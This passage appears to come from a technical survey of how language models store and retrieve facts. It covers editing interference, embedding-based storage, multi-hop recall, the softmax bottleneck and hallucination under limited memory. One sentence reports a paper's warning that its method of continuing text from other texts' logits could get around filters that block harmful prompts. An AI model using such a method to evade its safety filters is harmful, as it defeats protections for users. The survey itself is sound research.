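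Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, look for the cause of editing failures in pretrained models. ROME and related methods treat an MLP's output matrix as a linear memory. They change it so that the edited cue gives exactly the new output, while the outputs for other cues change as little as possible in squared error. Hu and colleagues show that after n edits, the output for an unedited fact j has moved by

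p₁ⱼδ₁ + p₂ⱼδ₂ + … + pₙⱼδₙ.

Here δᵢ is the correction that edit i made to its own fact, and pᵢⱼ is the overlap between the cues for facts i and j, measured after a rescaling that gives the cues equal spread in every direction. If the overlap is 0.1, fact j receives a tenth of the correction meant for fact i. If all the cues were perpendicular on this scale, editing would do no damage. Later edits damage already edited facts in the same way, so the oldest edits are damaged most.

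Hu and colleagues then measured the overlaps between 128 subjects in 11 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 13B. They found overlaps in every layer of every model. Most were close to zero, but a few were very large. Within a model family, the larger models' overlaps tended to cluster more tightly around zero. In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00. Hu and colleagues report that editing this layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language also makes it Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" overlapped just as much.

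They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails. The formula shows how overlap spreads an edit to other facts. ROME and MEMIT make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits, and small overlaps can add up over that many. But the main experiments measure how much the cues overlap, and don't test whether the facts with the largest overlaps are the ones that editing breaks. The most striking examples may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the two names in each pair end in the same characters, and by the first layer the model has had little chance to combine the end of a name with the rest of it.

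Ordinary training on new facts can do similar damage. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, it quickly lost what its MLPs had stored about the old ones.

Some of the damage may come from attention rather than overlap inside the MLP. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), ROME and MEMIT succeed because they make the model attend too much to the edited subject, which suppresses the other routes to the old fact without erasing it. The paper also cites Wang and colleagues, who identify the same excess attention as a cause of damage to unrelated facts. If so, making the cues in the MLP perpendicular would remove only part of the damage.

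## When the facts are stored in the embeddings

Most of the capacities in the last two sections are for models with random, fixed embeddings, so such a model has to store all its facts about France in its matrices. Language models also train their embeddings, so the vector for "France" can itself hold facts about France.

Training the embeddings matters most when they have few dimensions. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, gave each token a hidden list of yes-or-no properties and trained a one-layer transformer to name a token from a context of similar ones. When the embeddings had more dimensions than there were tokens, leaving them at their random starting values did not hurt recall. With fewer dimensions, training them improved recall. The more properties two tokens shared, the larger the dot product of their trained embeddings.

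### A vector built from answers

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that stores all its facts in the embeddings. The facts cover N subjects and R relations, and all relations draw their answers from the same list of N entities. No two subjects have the same answer for the same relation.

Each entity has a random code of 6 log₂ N entries, each +1 or −1. A subject's embedding consists of R blocks, and each block holds the code of one answer. France has the code of Paris in the block for capitals, the code of its president in the block for presidents, and so on. The embedding is thus a sum of R answer vectors, each moved to its own block. One more coordinate holds the number of the relation, which gives

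d = 6R log₂ N + 1.

For 10 relations and a million subjects, log₂ N is 19.93 and d is about 1,197.

Attention adds the vectors of the subject and the relation, so the MLP receives all ten answers and the number j of the relation in the question. For each block ℓ, it computes a penalty of 2|j − ℓ| and replaces every entry v of the block with

ReLU(v − penalty) − ReLU(−v − penalty).

In the block for relation j, the penalty is 0 and v is unchanged. In every other block, the penalty is at least 2, larger than the size of any entry, so both ReLUs output 0. The sum of the blocks is therefore just the code of the right answer. That code scores about 120 with itself and at most about 90 with any other entity's code, so the margin is about 30.

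This MLP contains no facts. It only selects, and it would work just as well for a different set of facts. Attention heads can do the selection instead if d is slightly larger, about 1,217. Each relation then has its own head of width 120, which attends to the subject only when the question is about that relation.

If each answer belongs to only one question, the model doesn't have to select anything. The answer's vector can combine a code for its subject with a code for its relation, so that it matches the question's vector, as on the circle. About 140 dimensions are then enough for the same ten million facts.

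None of this reduces the total storage. A million subject vectors with 1,197 coordinates each contain about 1.2 billion numbers, or 120 for each fact. Even at one bit per number, this is six times the 20 bits needed to specify one entity out of a million. The model does save computation, because it reads only one row of the embedding table for each token, however many rows there are. In contrast, it multiplies every token's vector by the MLP's matrices, which have to grow with the number of facts if the facts are stored there.

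### What training finds

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With trained embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall of up to 16 relations. With embeddings frozen at their random starting values, 16 relations took 512 dimensions. The formula would require 1,153, so training produced a much more compact arrangement than the one in the proof.

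The gap widens as the number of subjects, N, grows. For 8 relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects, the researchers searched for the smallest d that gave 95 per cent accuracy. With trained embeddings, this minimum d grew in proportion to log N, apart from a constant. With frozen embeddings and an MLP of 64 hidden neurons, it grew in proportion to N. When the MLP had 4d neurons instead, it grew as √N, as expected if the MLP stores the facts, because the number of weights in such an MLP grows as d².

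In the first of three further tests for the structure that the theory predicts, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map for each relation from the subjects' embeddings to the vectors of their answers. With enough dimensions, the maps were nearly perfect on subjects they hadn't been fitted on, but they did no better than chance when the embeddings were frozen.

The second test was to make the smallest change to a subject's vector that, according to the fitted map, would change its answer for one relation. The model usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the others.

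For the third test, the researchers froze the trained model, drew a new set of random facts, and used the fitted maps to calculate subject vectors encoding them. Without retraining, the old MLP answered the new questions with substantial accuracy. In models trained with frozen embeddings, the same procedure gave accuracy near chance. Garcia and colleagues had done the reverse when they replaced the MLP to change a model's facts about who wrote which books.

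### Signs of the same structure in pretrained models

A pretrained model rarely has one embedding for a whole name. "Marie Curie" is several tokens, which the model first has to combine. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a vector containing the answers could form in the middle layers instead. Later layers would still only have to select the right answer from it, but the weights of earlier layers would have to supply the answers, so most of the reduction in computation would be lost.

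They tested five models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, on 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the model's vector for the subject to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They then scored the map on other subjects by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for people and between 0.44 and 0.58 for the other categories.

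Some of this probably comes from clues in the names. For people, the score was already 0.44 before the first layer, when the model hasn't yet combined the tokens of a name. A surname can suggest a country or language even if the model knows nothing about the person. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is better evidence for stored facts. In a separate test on facts the models demonstrably knew, the maps put the right token first 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. Neither test shows that the models use this structure to answer.

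### Questions that chain facts together

Answering "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" takes two facts. The vector for x contains the wife's code, but her mother's code is in the wife's embedding, which the model looks up only if the wife's name appears in the text. To answer in one pass, a model has to find the second fact somewhere else.

Ravfogel and colleagues give two k-layer constructions for answering k-step questions. One stores every fact in an MLP with about N × R neurons, which serves as a lookup table at each step. The other puts the answers to all R^k possible chains into the subject's embedding, and each layer discards the branches that don't match the next relation. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, a form of chain-of-thought, a single layer is enough because the embedding of each name it writes holds the answers for the next step.

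The table gives the embedding dimension for a million subjects and 10 relations. These constructions use plain 20-bit binary codes, which are shorter than the random codes above but leave a smaller margin.

| Steps | All chains in the embedding | Facts in an MLP with 10 million neurons | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 30 | 228 |
| 2 | 2,007 | 31 | 230 |
| 3 | 20,008 | 32 | 232 |
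| 4 | 200,009 | 33 | 234 |

A counting argument shows that some such trade-off is unavoidable. A model that answers every k-step question correctly must distinguish at least (N!)^(R−1) sets of facts, so its weights and embeddings together need enough bits to tell them apart. When subjects' chains never meet, a similar count shows that the R^k answers for each subject must fit into its own embedding or into the weights.

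However, the resulting bound is weak at practical sizes. It constrains long chains only if N is much larger than R^(2k). For a million subjects, 10 relations and three steps, it rules out nothing once each embedding holds 167 bits, or about eleven 16-bit numbers. The steep growth in the table is therefore only known to apply to these two constructions, and one that grows more slowly could exist.

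In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, one-layer models with trained embeddings were almost always right when they wrote out their steps, even with four steps and 16 relations. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew. The constructions without written steps use k layers, so some of that drop may be due to the models having too few layers.

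Large models also have trouble with such questions. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested open models with reasoning switched off, using only chains in which the model knew every fact. Versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-step questions from memory, and at most 12 per cent of those with four or more steps. When the prompt stated the facts, they answered every two-step question correctly. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions, on a different set of questions.

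These failures can have causes other than a lack of room. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-step questions about some of them. It learned every fact, but failed on new two-step questions if the second fact had never been used in a two-step question during training. The lower layers found the intermediate entity, but the upper layers couldn't take the next step. On one-step questions, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers had only learned to pass it on. The model answered the new two-step questions much better when the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, which let it apply the same lookup twice.

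Extra text can help a model answer two-step questions even if it contains no intermediate answers. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46 to 60 per cent. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that written reasoning also improves recall of single facts, both because it allows extra computation and because related facts act as cues. The construction by Ravfogel and colleagues doesn't explain the gain on single facts, since recalling one needs no intermediate lookup.

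### Geometric memory

Learned embeddings can also place entities close together that never appeared together in training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this geometric memory. The paper treats the facts as a graph, with entities as nodes and stored links as edges. In an associative memory, the score for a link between u and v is φ(u)ᵀWφ(v), where the vectors φ are random and the matrix W stores the links. In the simplest geometric memory, the score is just φ(u)·φ(v), so the arrangement of the vectors has to encode the links. Storing links this way amounts to factorising the graph's table of links, usually at low rank.

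A graph with two links, Paris–France and France–Seine, shows the effect. Its table has a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. If we keep only the direction with the largest eigenvalue, both stored links score 0.50, and Paris–Seine scores 0.35 although it was never stored. This new link happens to be true, but the same arithmetic would also link two entities that are unrelated except for a shared neighbour.

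Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether such links are useful on graphs in which many separate paths lead out from one central node. They trained transformers on all the individual links and, for 75 per cent of the paths, on naming the first node when given the last. On the remaining paths, the transformers named the first node with 100 per cent accuracy in some graphs, including ones with tens of thousands of nodes. A model using a lookup table would have to go back one link at a time, up to ten times, without writing out the steps, whereas a model with geometric memory only has to compare vectors, because nodes on the same path have similar ones. This doesn't contradict the limit on chained questions, because that limit applies to arbitrary facts and this task needs only one label per path.

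The geometry appeared even in small models that had more than enough room for a lookup table, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the low rank. It also appeared when the models trained only on individual links. On small graphs, gradient descent could find the table in two steps, while the geometry took about 100. The researchers trace the geometry to a tendency of simpler two-layer models to keep only the leading eigenvectors, but they leave open why deeper models learn it instead of the table. They also warn that it may make retrieval less accurate and produce false associations.

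Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, measured a related kind of false association. They fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. For example, everyone who lived in a given country used the same programming language, but the training data gave the language for only 20 per cent of them. The researchers then checked where the models ranked that language among ten candidates for the other people. The top rank was 0, so random guessing would average 4.5. Across four kinds of arbitrary pairing and five models, the average rank was below 2 in 17 of 20 cases. When the pairing matched the real world, as between cities and their languages, the average rank was at most 0.13.

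Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer with separate output and value matrices, where the value matrix in effect gives each person a learned vector. When they merged the two matrices into one OV matrix, the model still learned the training facts but no longer applied the pairing to new people. They attribute the difference to gradient descent, which favours a small sum of singular values when the matrices are separate and so fills in missing entries to match the pattern of the others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues doubt that this explains their own results, because a model that memorises every link has no missing entries to fill in.

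### Which errors to expect

Two countries with many facts in common would have similar embeddings in this kind of storage, so one might expect a model to confuse them. Ravfogel and colleagues also predict another error, in which the model picks the right subject but the wrong relation. When there are too few dimensions, the blocks have to overlap, and the MLP can't fully separate one answer from the others. They classified the errors of models that were too small for 16 relations and 4,096 subjects:

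| Embeddings | d | Accuracy | Right subject, wrong relation | Right relation, similar subject | Close to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Trained | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Random errors | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

The last three columns are shares of all errors. Models with trained embeddings mostly confused facts about the same subject, and did so far more often than models with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy. At 48 dimensions, the models with trained embeddings assigned an average of 36 per cent of the probability to the right answer and 34 per cent to the subject's other answers.

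Confusion between similar subjects was rare, though more than ten times as common as expected by chance. It had little opportunity to occur because the facts were random and no two subjects had the same answer to the same relation, so no pair was alike in the way that Slovakia and Slovenia are. The test also made relations unusually easy to confuse, since any entity could be the answer to any relation. A real model could rule out "physicist" as a person's place of birth, but perhaps not the place where that person died.

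Ravfogel and colleagues leave the same classification in pretrained models to future work. Among the work on geometry, *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) comes closest to it. It uses a score computed from a model's internal vectors to predict which facts Llama 2 7B will miss in another language. The score did better than a random ranking in nine of ten languages, but it doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give.

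## The output layer: words that cannot be scored independently

A transformer has to express every answer through the unembedding matrix, wherever the answer is stored. This matrix has one vector for each token, which is the same in every context. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with h, the residual stream at the last position. Tokens with related vectors get related scores, so for some combinations of answers, no h gives the right probabilities.

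Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, described the limit for recurrent networks, which preceded transformers, but their argument covers any model that ends in dot products and a softmax. Stack the vectors h for N contexts into an N × d matrix H, and the vectors of M tokens into an M × d matrix W. The table of all scores is HWᵀ, so its rank is at most d. To get log-probabilities, softmax subtracts one number from each row:

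log p(x | c) = h_c·w_x − log Z_c,

where Z_c is the sum of the exponentials of all scores in context c. The subtracted table has equal entries within each row and therefore rank 1, so the log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1. If the true log-probabilities of a language have a higher rank, no model of width d can get them all right, however large the rest of the network is.

Yang and colleagues could only hypothesise that the true rank is higher, because nobody has access to the true distribution. They noted that "korea" often follows "north" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on US history, and they doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could account for all such shifts. At the time, d was typically a few hundred, while vocabularies had up to about 100,000 entries.

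Their remedy, the mixture of softmaxes, computes several probability distributions for each context and averages them. The logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms, so the rank limit no longer applies. Averaging the vectors h instead would produce another single vector, and the limit would remain. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the mixture lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. A perplexity of 50 means that a model predicts the text as well as if it chose among 50 equally likely words each time.

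The gain doesn't prove that rank was the problem. *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* (2021) disputes that higher rank reliably goes with better predictions.

### Two right answers with wrong ones between them

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, give a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on d. In their example, the model has to predict whether an undecided jester will bow first to the woman or to the king. An h that scores both words highly should lie near the midpoint of their vectors. But the vectors of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" roughly form a parallelogram, so "queen" and "man" have nearly the same midpoint.

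In general, suppose that w₁ + w₄ = w₂ + w₃. Taking the dot product with h shows that the scores of words 1 and 4 have the same sum as those of words 2 and 3. All four probabilities have the same denominator Z, so

p₁p₄ = p₂p₃.

Suppose the correct probabilities are 45 per cent each for "king" and "woman" (words 1 and 4) and 5 per cent each for "queen" and "man". The left side would be 0.2025 and the right side 0.0025, so no h can produce these probabilities.

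The best fit by cross-entropy gives all four words 25 per cent. The loss is −0.45 ln(p₁p₄) − 0.05 ln(p₂p₃). The two products share the same value q, so the loss equals −0.5 ln q and falls as q rises. Two positive numbers with product q add up to at least 2√q, so the four probabilities add up to at least 4√q. Their total can't exceed 1, so q is at most 1/16, and it reaches 1/16 only when each probability is 25 per cent. A model that samples from this distribution produces "queen" or "man" half the time instead of one time in ten.

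The model can, however, favour two neighbouring corners over the other two. If "king" and "queen" have 45 per cent each and the other two words 5 per cent each, both products are 0.0225. In effect, h specifies royalty and leaves gender open. "King or woman" instead requires gender to depend on royalty, male if royal and female if not. A sum of separate contributions can't express this, just as it couldn't express "red up" and "blue down".

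This limit causes little error when a question has one right answer, such as the capital of France. If "king" should have a probability of 97 per cent and the other three words 1 per cent each, the best fit gives "king" 96.04 per cent, its two neighbours 1.96 per cent each and "woman" 0.04 per cent. The problem is more likely to matter when someone asks for any one of a composer's operas, or when a model has narrowed an answer down to two candidates. Chang and McCallum suggest that some hallucinations could arise this way, but they don't measure how many.

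They tested the geometry by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, with its output vectors frozen, on sentences in which either of two words could come next. The words came from standard lists of analogies, and the test used word pairs that were not in the fine-tuning data. The table compares the perplexity of a single softmax with that of a mixture of three softmaxes.

| Type of analogy | Opposite corners | Neighbouring corners |
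|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 3.30 → 2.18 | 2.42 → 2.26 |
| World capitals | 2.00 → 1.60 | 1.91 → 1.70 |
| Cities and states | 2.25 → 1.85 | 2.26 → 2.04 |
| Family words | 2.95 → 2.82 | 2.38 → 2.27 |

For the three geographical lists, the mixture helped more with opposite corners than with adjacent ones, as the theory predicts. For family words, it helped only a little, and by about the same amount for both.

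Real parallelograms are also inexact. If w₁ + w₄ = w₂ + w₃ + ε, where ε is a small vector, then the ratio of p₁p₄ to p₂p₃ is e^(h·ε). In an illustration by Chang and McCallum, ε has length 0.01 and h has length 20, so the ratio is at most 1.22. The target probabilities of 45 and 5 per cent require a ratio of 81.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the mismatch can be much larger. When the choice was between Paris and Germany, the single softmax gave Paris 89.3 per cent, France 4.5 and Germany 3.3. That leaves at most 2.9 per cent for Berlin, the fourth corner of the parallelogram, so the product for Paris and Germany was at least 22 times the product for France and Berlin. An exact parallelogram would make the two products equal, so it can't be the reason the model ranked France above Germany. An extended version of the mixture gave Paris 54.4 per cent and Germany 38.9.

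The extended mixture had a small benefit on ProtoQA, a set of questions with several acceptable answers. For example, showering and eating breakfast are the most common answers to a question about what people usually do before leaving for work. With GPT-2 medium, the mixture left accuracy for the top answer at 34.1 per cent and raised accuracy for the top three from 35.2 to 36.7 per cent.

### How often the limit matters

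The parallelograms come from how training arranges the word vectors, not from a shortage of dimensions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that, for any vocabulary, two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability to any desired accuracy.

The circle from the first section shows why. If the tokens are placed around it, h can point at the most likely one. When h has length 0, every token has the same probability, and as h gets longer, the most likely token's probability rises towards 1, so some length gives that token the right probability. That length could be impractically large, however. With 50,000 tokens, h would need a length of about 250 million to make the most likely token seven times as likely as its neighbour.

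Four dimensions are enough for any two tokens to share first place. Give the token at angle θ the vector (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ). For any two angles a and b, some h then gives every token the score

−(1 − cos(θ − a))(1 − cos(θ − b)),

apart from a constant that softmax ignores. The score is zero at a and b and negative everywhere else. Godey and Artzi cite a more general result by Basri and Jacobs about the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

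Training could still arrange the vectors so that some tokens never come first. This happens if a token's vector lies inside the shape whose corners are other tokens' vectors. Its score is then a weighted average of the corners' scores, so some corner always scores at least as high. Two dimensions also allow only 12 of the 24 rankings of four tokens.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for tokens that no h can put first. They found none in the language models, which included BERT and GPT-2. Thirteen translation models had some, mostly single characters and garbled fragments. Only two were word stems, both rare by-products of the way the software splits words. The search shows that some h would put each remaining token first, but not that the network ever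 produces that h. It also tested only whether a token can come first, so it doesn't cover questions with two right answers.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) estimated how much the rank limit harms whole distributions. For about 84,000 snippets from the Pythia models' training data, Izzo counted how often each token came next. Izzo then fitted a table of scores directly to these frequencies, without a network. The only constraint on the table was a rank limit of 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

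The error of this table is an upper bound on the error that the rank limit forces on these snippets. Izzo reports it as a distribution over snippets. It is far smaller than the gap between even the largest trained models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and their training data, so most of that gap must have other causes, at least for this sample.

The sample is small compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions that each model made in training, though its snippets occur about 254 billion times in the data. Many of the snippets are also easy for a low-rank table to represent. Half have an entropy of at most 0.24 nats, equivalent to fewer than 1.3 equally likely continuations, and the circle example shows that a single likely continuation needs little rank. Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for many more snippets.

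The trained models did worst where many continuations were possible. Among snippets that occurred at least 10,000 times, the rank correlation between entropy and deviation was 0.81 for the largest model. The models did better on longer snippets.

### Low rank across whole sequences

Trained models have more low-rank structure than their output layer requires. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables with one row for each opening text and one column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token after it. The width d doesn't limit the rank of these tables to d, because every continuation produces a new h. With 10,000 continuations, the output layer alone would allow a rank of up to 10,000 × d.

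Yet tables of much lower rank approximated these well. In OLMo-7B, the i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536, and most other models also had exponents slightly above 1/2. When the exponent is above 1/2, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum, so for any given accuracy, some fixed rank is enough however large the table grows.

That fixed rank could be large. If the exponent were exactly 0.536 at every size, capturing half of the sum of squares would take about 8,600 dimensions, and capturing 90 per cent would take about 40 trillion. Unrelated facts, whose tables have high rank, would presumably be part of this long tail.

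The structure isn't present in an untrained model, where the exponent was about 0.37, but it appears early in training. Golowich and colleagues used it to continue a text without showing the model that text during generation. They expressed the text's row of scores as a weighted sum of the rows for other texts, then applied the same weights to the model's scores for those other texts as the continuation grew. This worked to some extent even when the other texts were nonsense strings of shuffled tokens. They warn that someone could use the method to get around filters that block harmful prompts.

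### What the training signal loses

Godey and Artzi accept that the output layer limits what a model can express, but argue that it does more harm during training. At each position, training computes an error for every token, which is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if that token came next. Multiplying these M errors by the unembedding matrix gives the correction to h. The correction has only d numbers, so any part of the error perpendicular to the matrix's d columns is lost.

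In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the part that disappeared had 95 to 99 per cent of the error's length, so by Pythagoras the part that remained had about 14 to 31 per cent. A random matrix would do about as badly. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, it would keep √(768/50,257), or 12 per cent, of the length.

These figures alone don't show that training suffers. The correction is still the exact gradient for h, and the lost part consists only of changes to the scores that no change in h could produce. The evidence for harm comes from two experiments.

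In the first experiment, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters. All had the same transformer layers, 4,096 dimensions wide, but the rank of the output layer was limited to between 32 and 4,096. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss the lowest-rank model reached after 11 billion, so it learned about 16 times as fast. Even between ranks 2,048 and 4,096, average benchmark scores differed by 0.55 points. However, a narrow output layer also limits what a model can express, so this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

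The second experiment used an artificial language in which every text repeats one randomly chosen token. Two dimensions are enough to express this rule. A model with 576 dimensions learned it for small vocabularies, but did worse as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 tokens, it didn't converge properly at any learning rate that Godey and Artzi tried. The failure can't be explained by a lack of dimensions to express the rule, but having fewer examples of each token might contribute. The amount of training text stayed the same, so each token appeared about 300 times in the largest vocabulary and about 40,000 times in the smallest.

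A mixture of softmaxes wouldn't remove this bottleneck, because it still computes all its probabilities from the d numbers in h. Godey and Artzi tried three other fixes, including a penalty for losing too much of the error, and all three slowed training.

### A second route for words already in the text

"King" and "woman" appear in the sentence about the jester, while "queen" and "man" don't. In *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word*, Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave the model one vector for scoring words in the context and another for scoring all other words. Because the two pairs are scored with different vectors, the parallelogram no longer ties the four scores together. In GPT-2 small, this change lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 24.08 to 23.56.

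In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) train a similar addition from the start. A second output head compares h with a vector for each earlier position in the text and spreads probability over those positions. A token's copying probability is the sum of the probabilities at all positions where it occurs. The ordinary output layer sets the copying head's weight, and the copying head can pass the prediction back to the ordinary layer if nothing in the text fits.

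This head also lets more of the training signal through, because its errors are computed over the positions in the text instead of the whole vocabulary. With 1.7 billion parameters and full attention, models with the head reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times as fast, and their average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 63.1 per cent, up from 62.5. The head added about 3 per cent to the computation. When attention covered only the last 256 tokens, models with the head reached that loss twice as fast. Models with the copying head also learned the artificial language at every vocabulary size up to about 512,000 tokens, at which an ordinary model reached 34 per cent accuracy.

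Two controls support the explanation based on the training signal. When Godey and Artzi stopped the copying head's gradients from reaching the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. The head also did not improve models that read text as bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 tokens is too small to create a bottleneck at the output.

The models with a copying head even became better at predicting tokens they didn't copy. But the head can only copy words already in the text, so when a question about the capital of France doesn't mention Paris, the model still has to produce the answer through the unembedding matrix.

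## Telling stored facts from plausible falsehoods with limited memory

A model that ranks Paris first for the capital of France will also rank some city first for a country that doesn't exist. To reject that city, it has to tell the claims it has stored from plausible ones it hasn't. Guo and Li, in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat this as testing membership in a set of n true claims, which the model has only limited memory to store. For any plausible claim, the model must return a confidence between 0 and 1 that the claim belongs to the set.

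Computer scientists have studied this problem since at least 1970, when Burton Bloom described the Bloom filter. The filter is an array of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each turn an item's text into a seemingly random position in the array, and the filter stores the item by setting the bits at those positions to 1. To test an item, the filter computes its positions the same way and accepts the item if all the bits there are 1. It never rejects a stored item, but it falsely accepts another item if stored items happen to have set all of that item's bits. The filter takes much less memory than a list because it doesn't keep the items themselves.

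### The price of a fact in bits

A simple scheme shows how much memory such a test needs. It uses a long public list of random functions, each of which accepts any given claim with probability 1/4. A function accepts all n facts with probability 1 in 4ⁿ, so finding one that does takes about 4ⁿ tries. Storing its position in the list takes about 2n bits, or 2 bits per fact, and the function accepts a quarter of all falsehoods. In general, using b bits per fact reduces the share of accepted falsehoods to 2^(−b). Carter and colleagues proved in 1978 that no test that accepts every fact can do better when true claims are a vanishing share of the plausible ones.

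Guo and Li extend this result to confidence scores of any kind. Suppose that the scores of facts follow a distribution P and those of falsehoods a distribution Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

measures in bits how much P differs from Q, and is zero if they are the same. The chance that n scores drawn from Q look like a typical sample from P is about 2^(−n·KL), so the search through random functions takes about 2^(n·KL) attempts. The theorem states that the smallest possible memory per fact is the smallest KL(P‖Q) that keeps the errors within chosen limits. It holds for any method of storage as n grows and the share of true claims shrinks to zero. A hash table has no overlapping vectors and no cross-talk, but it is subject to the same bound.

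A memory can also reduce false acceptances by missing some facts. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* gives a formula for this trade-off. If a memory with b bits per fact accepts a share α of the facts, the share of falsehoods it accepts is at least

2^(−(b + h(α))/α),

where h(α) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability α, which is 1 bit when α is 1/2. With 4 bits per fact, accepting every fact means accepting at least 6.25 per cent of falsehoods. Accepting only half of the facts lowers this to about 0.1 per cent. Storing a chosen half with 8 bits each would give 0.4 per cent. The better scheme saves memory by leaving open which half it keeps.

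Changing the threshold for accepting a claim only moves a model along this trade-off. In the theorem's limit, a model with a finite number of bits per fact cannot accept a fixed share of the facts while rejecting all falsehoods.

### The same confidence for facts and for some falsehoods

A model trained to judge claims usually minimises log-loss, which is −ln x for a fact that gets confidence x and −ln(1 − x) for a falsehood that does. Guo and Li prove that, under this loss, only one pair of score distributions makes the best use of limited memory. In that pair, every fact gets the same confidence, a share q = 2^(−b) of the falsehoods also gets that confidence, and all other falsehoods get 0.

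Part of the reason is that when only falsehoods receive a certain score, lowering that score to 0 reduces the loss and takes no extra memory. Forgetting a fact completely would mean giving it a confidence of 0, which would make the loss infinite. Any threshold that removes the falsehoods that share the facts' score also removes the facts.

The shared confidence depends on how training weights the two kinds of error. If facts and falsehoods count equally, it is 1/(1 + q). With 2 bits per fact, the facts and 25 per cent of the falsehoods get a confidence of 80 per cent. With 10 bits, the facts and about 0.1 per cent of the falsehoods get 99.9 per cent. These confidences are correct for an equal mix of facts and falsehoods, but they can be far too high in use. A birthday has 364 false alternatives, and with 2 bits per fact, 91 of them get the same 80 per cent confidence as the right date.

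With 10 bits per fact, each wrong date has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being accepted. If the errors are independent, the model has about a 30 per cent chance of accepting at least one of the 364 wrong dates. However, the formula used here assumes that true claims are rarer than 1 in 365. When 1 claim in 365 is true, an exact list of the true ones takes only 9.95 bits per fact. If the model also uses the rule that everyone has exactly one birthday, log₂ 365, or 8.5 bits, is enough. An optimal memory with 10 bits per fact would therefore make no mistakes.

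The formula works better when there are more alternatives. For a full date of birth within a century, 10 bits narrow about 36,500 dates to about 36, and the model has no way to choose among them.

Even here, a model could forget some facts instead of accepting false ones. By the paper's formula for a finite number of claims, 10 bits per fact are enough to accept about 63 per cent of these dates of birth and almost no false ones. Log-loss rules out this solution because its penalty for forgetting is so large. The result that hallucination is optimal therefore depends on the loss as well as the shortage of memory.

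### Tests on random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. At each training step, the models saw all of these strings and an equal number of new random strings labelled false. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters and stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Even the largest could therefore store only about 4 bits per string, while an exact list would take about 58 bits per string.

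Most false strings scored near 0, but some scored as high as the true ones, as the theory predicts. When training gave more weight to the true strings, the models recognised them better but accepted more false ones. They also stored less information per string. With little weight on the true strings, the scores of both groups spread out instead of gathering at two values.

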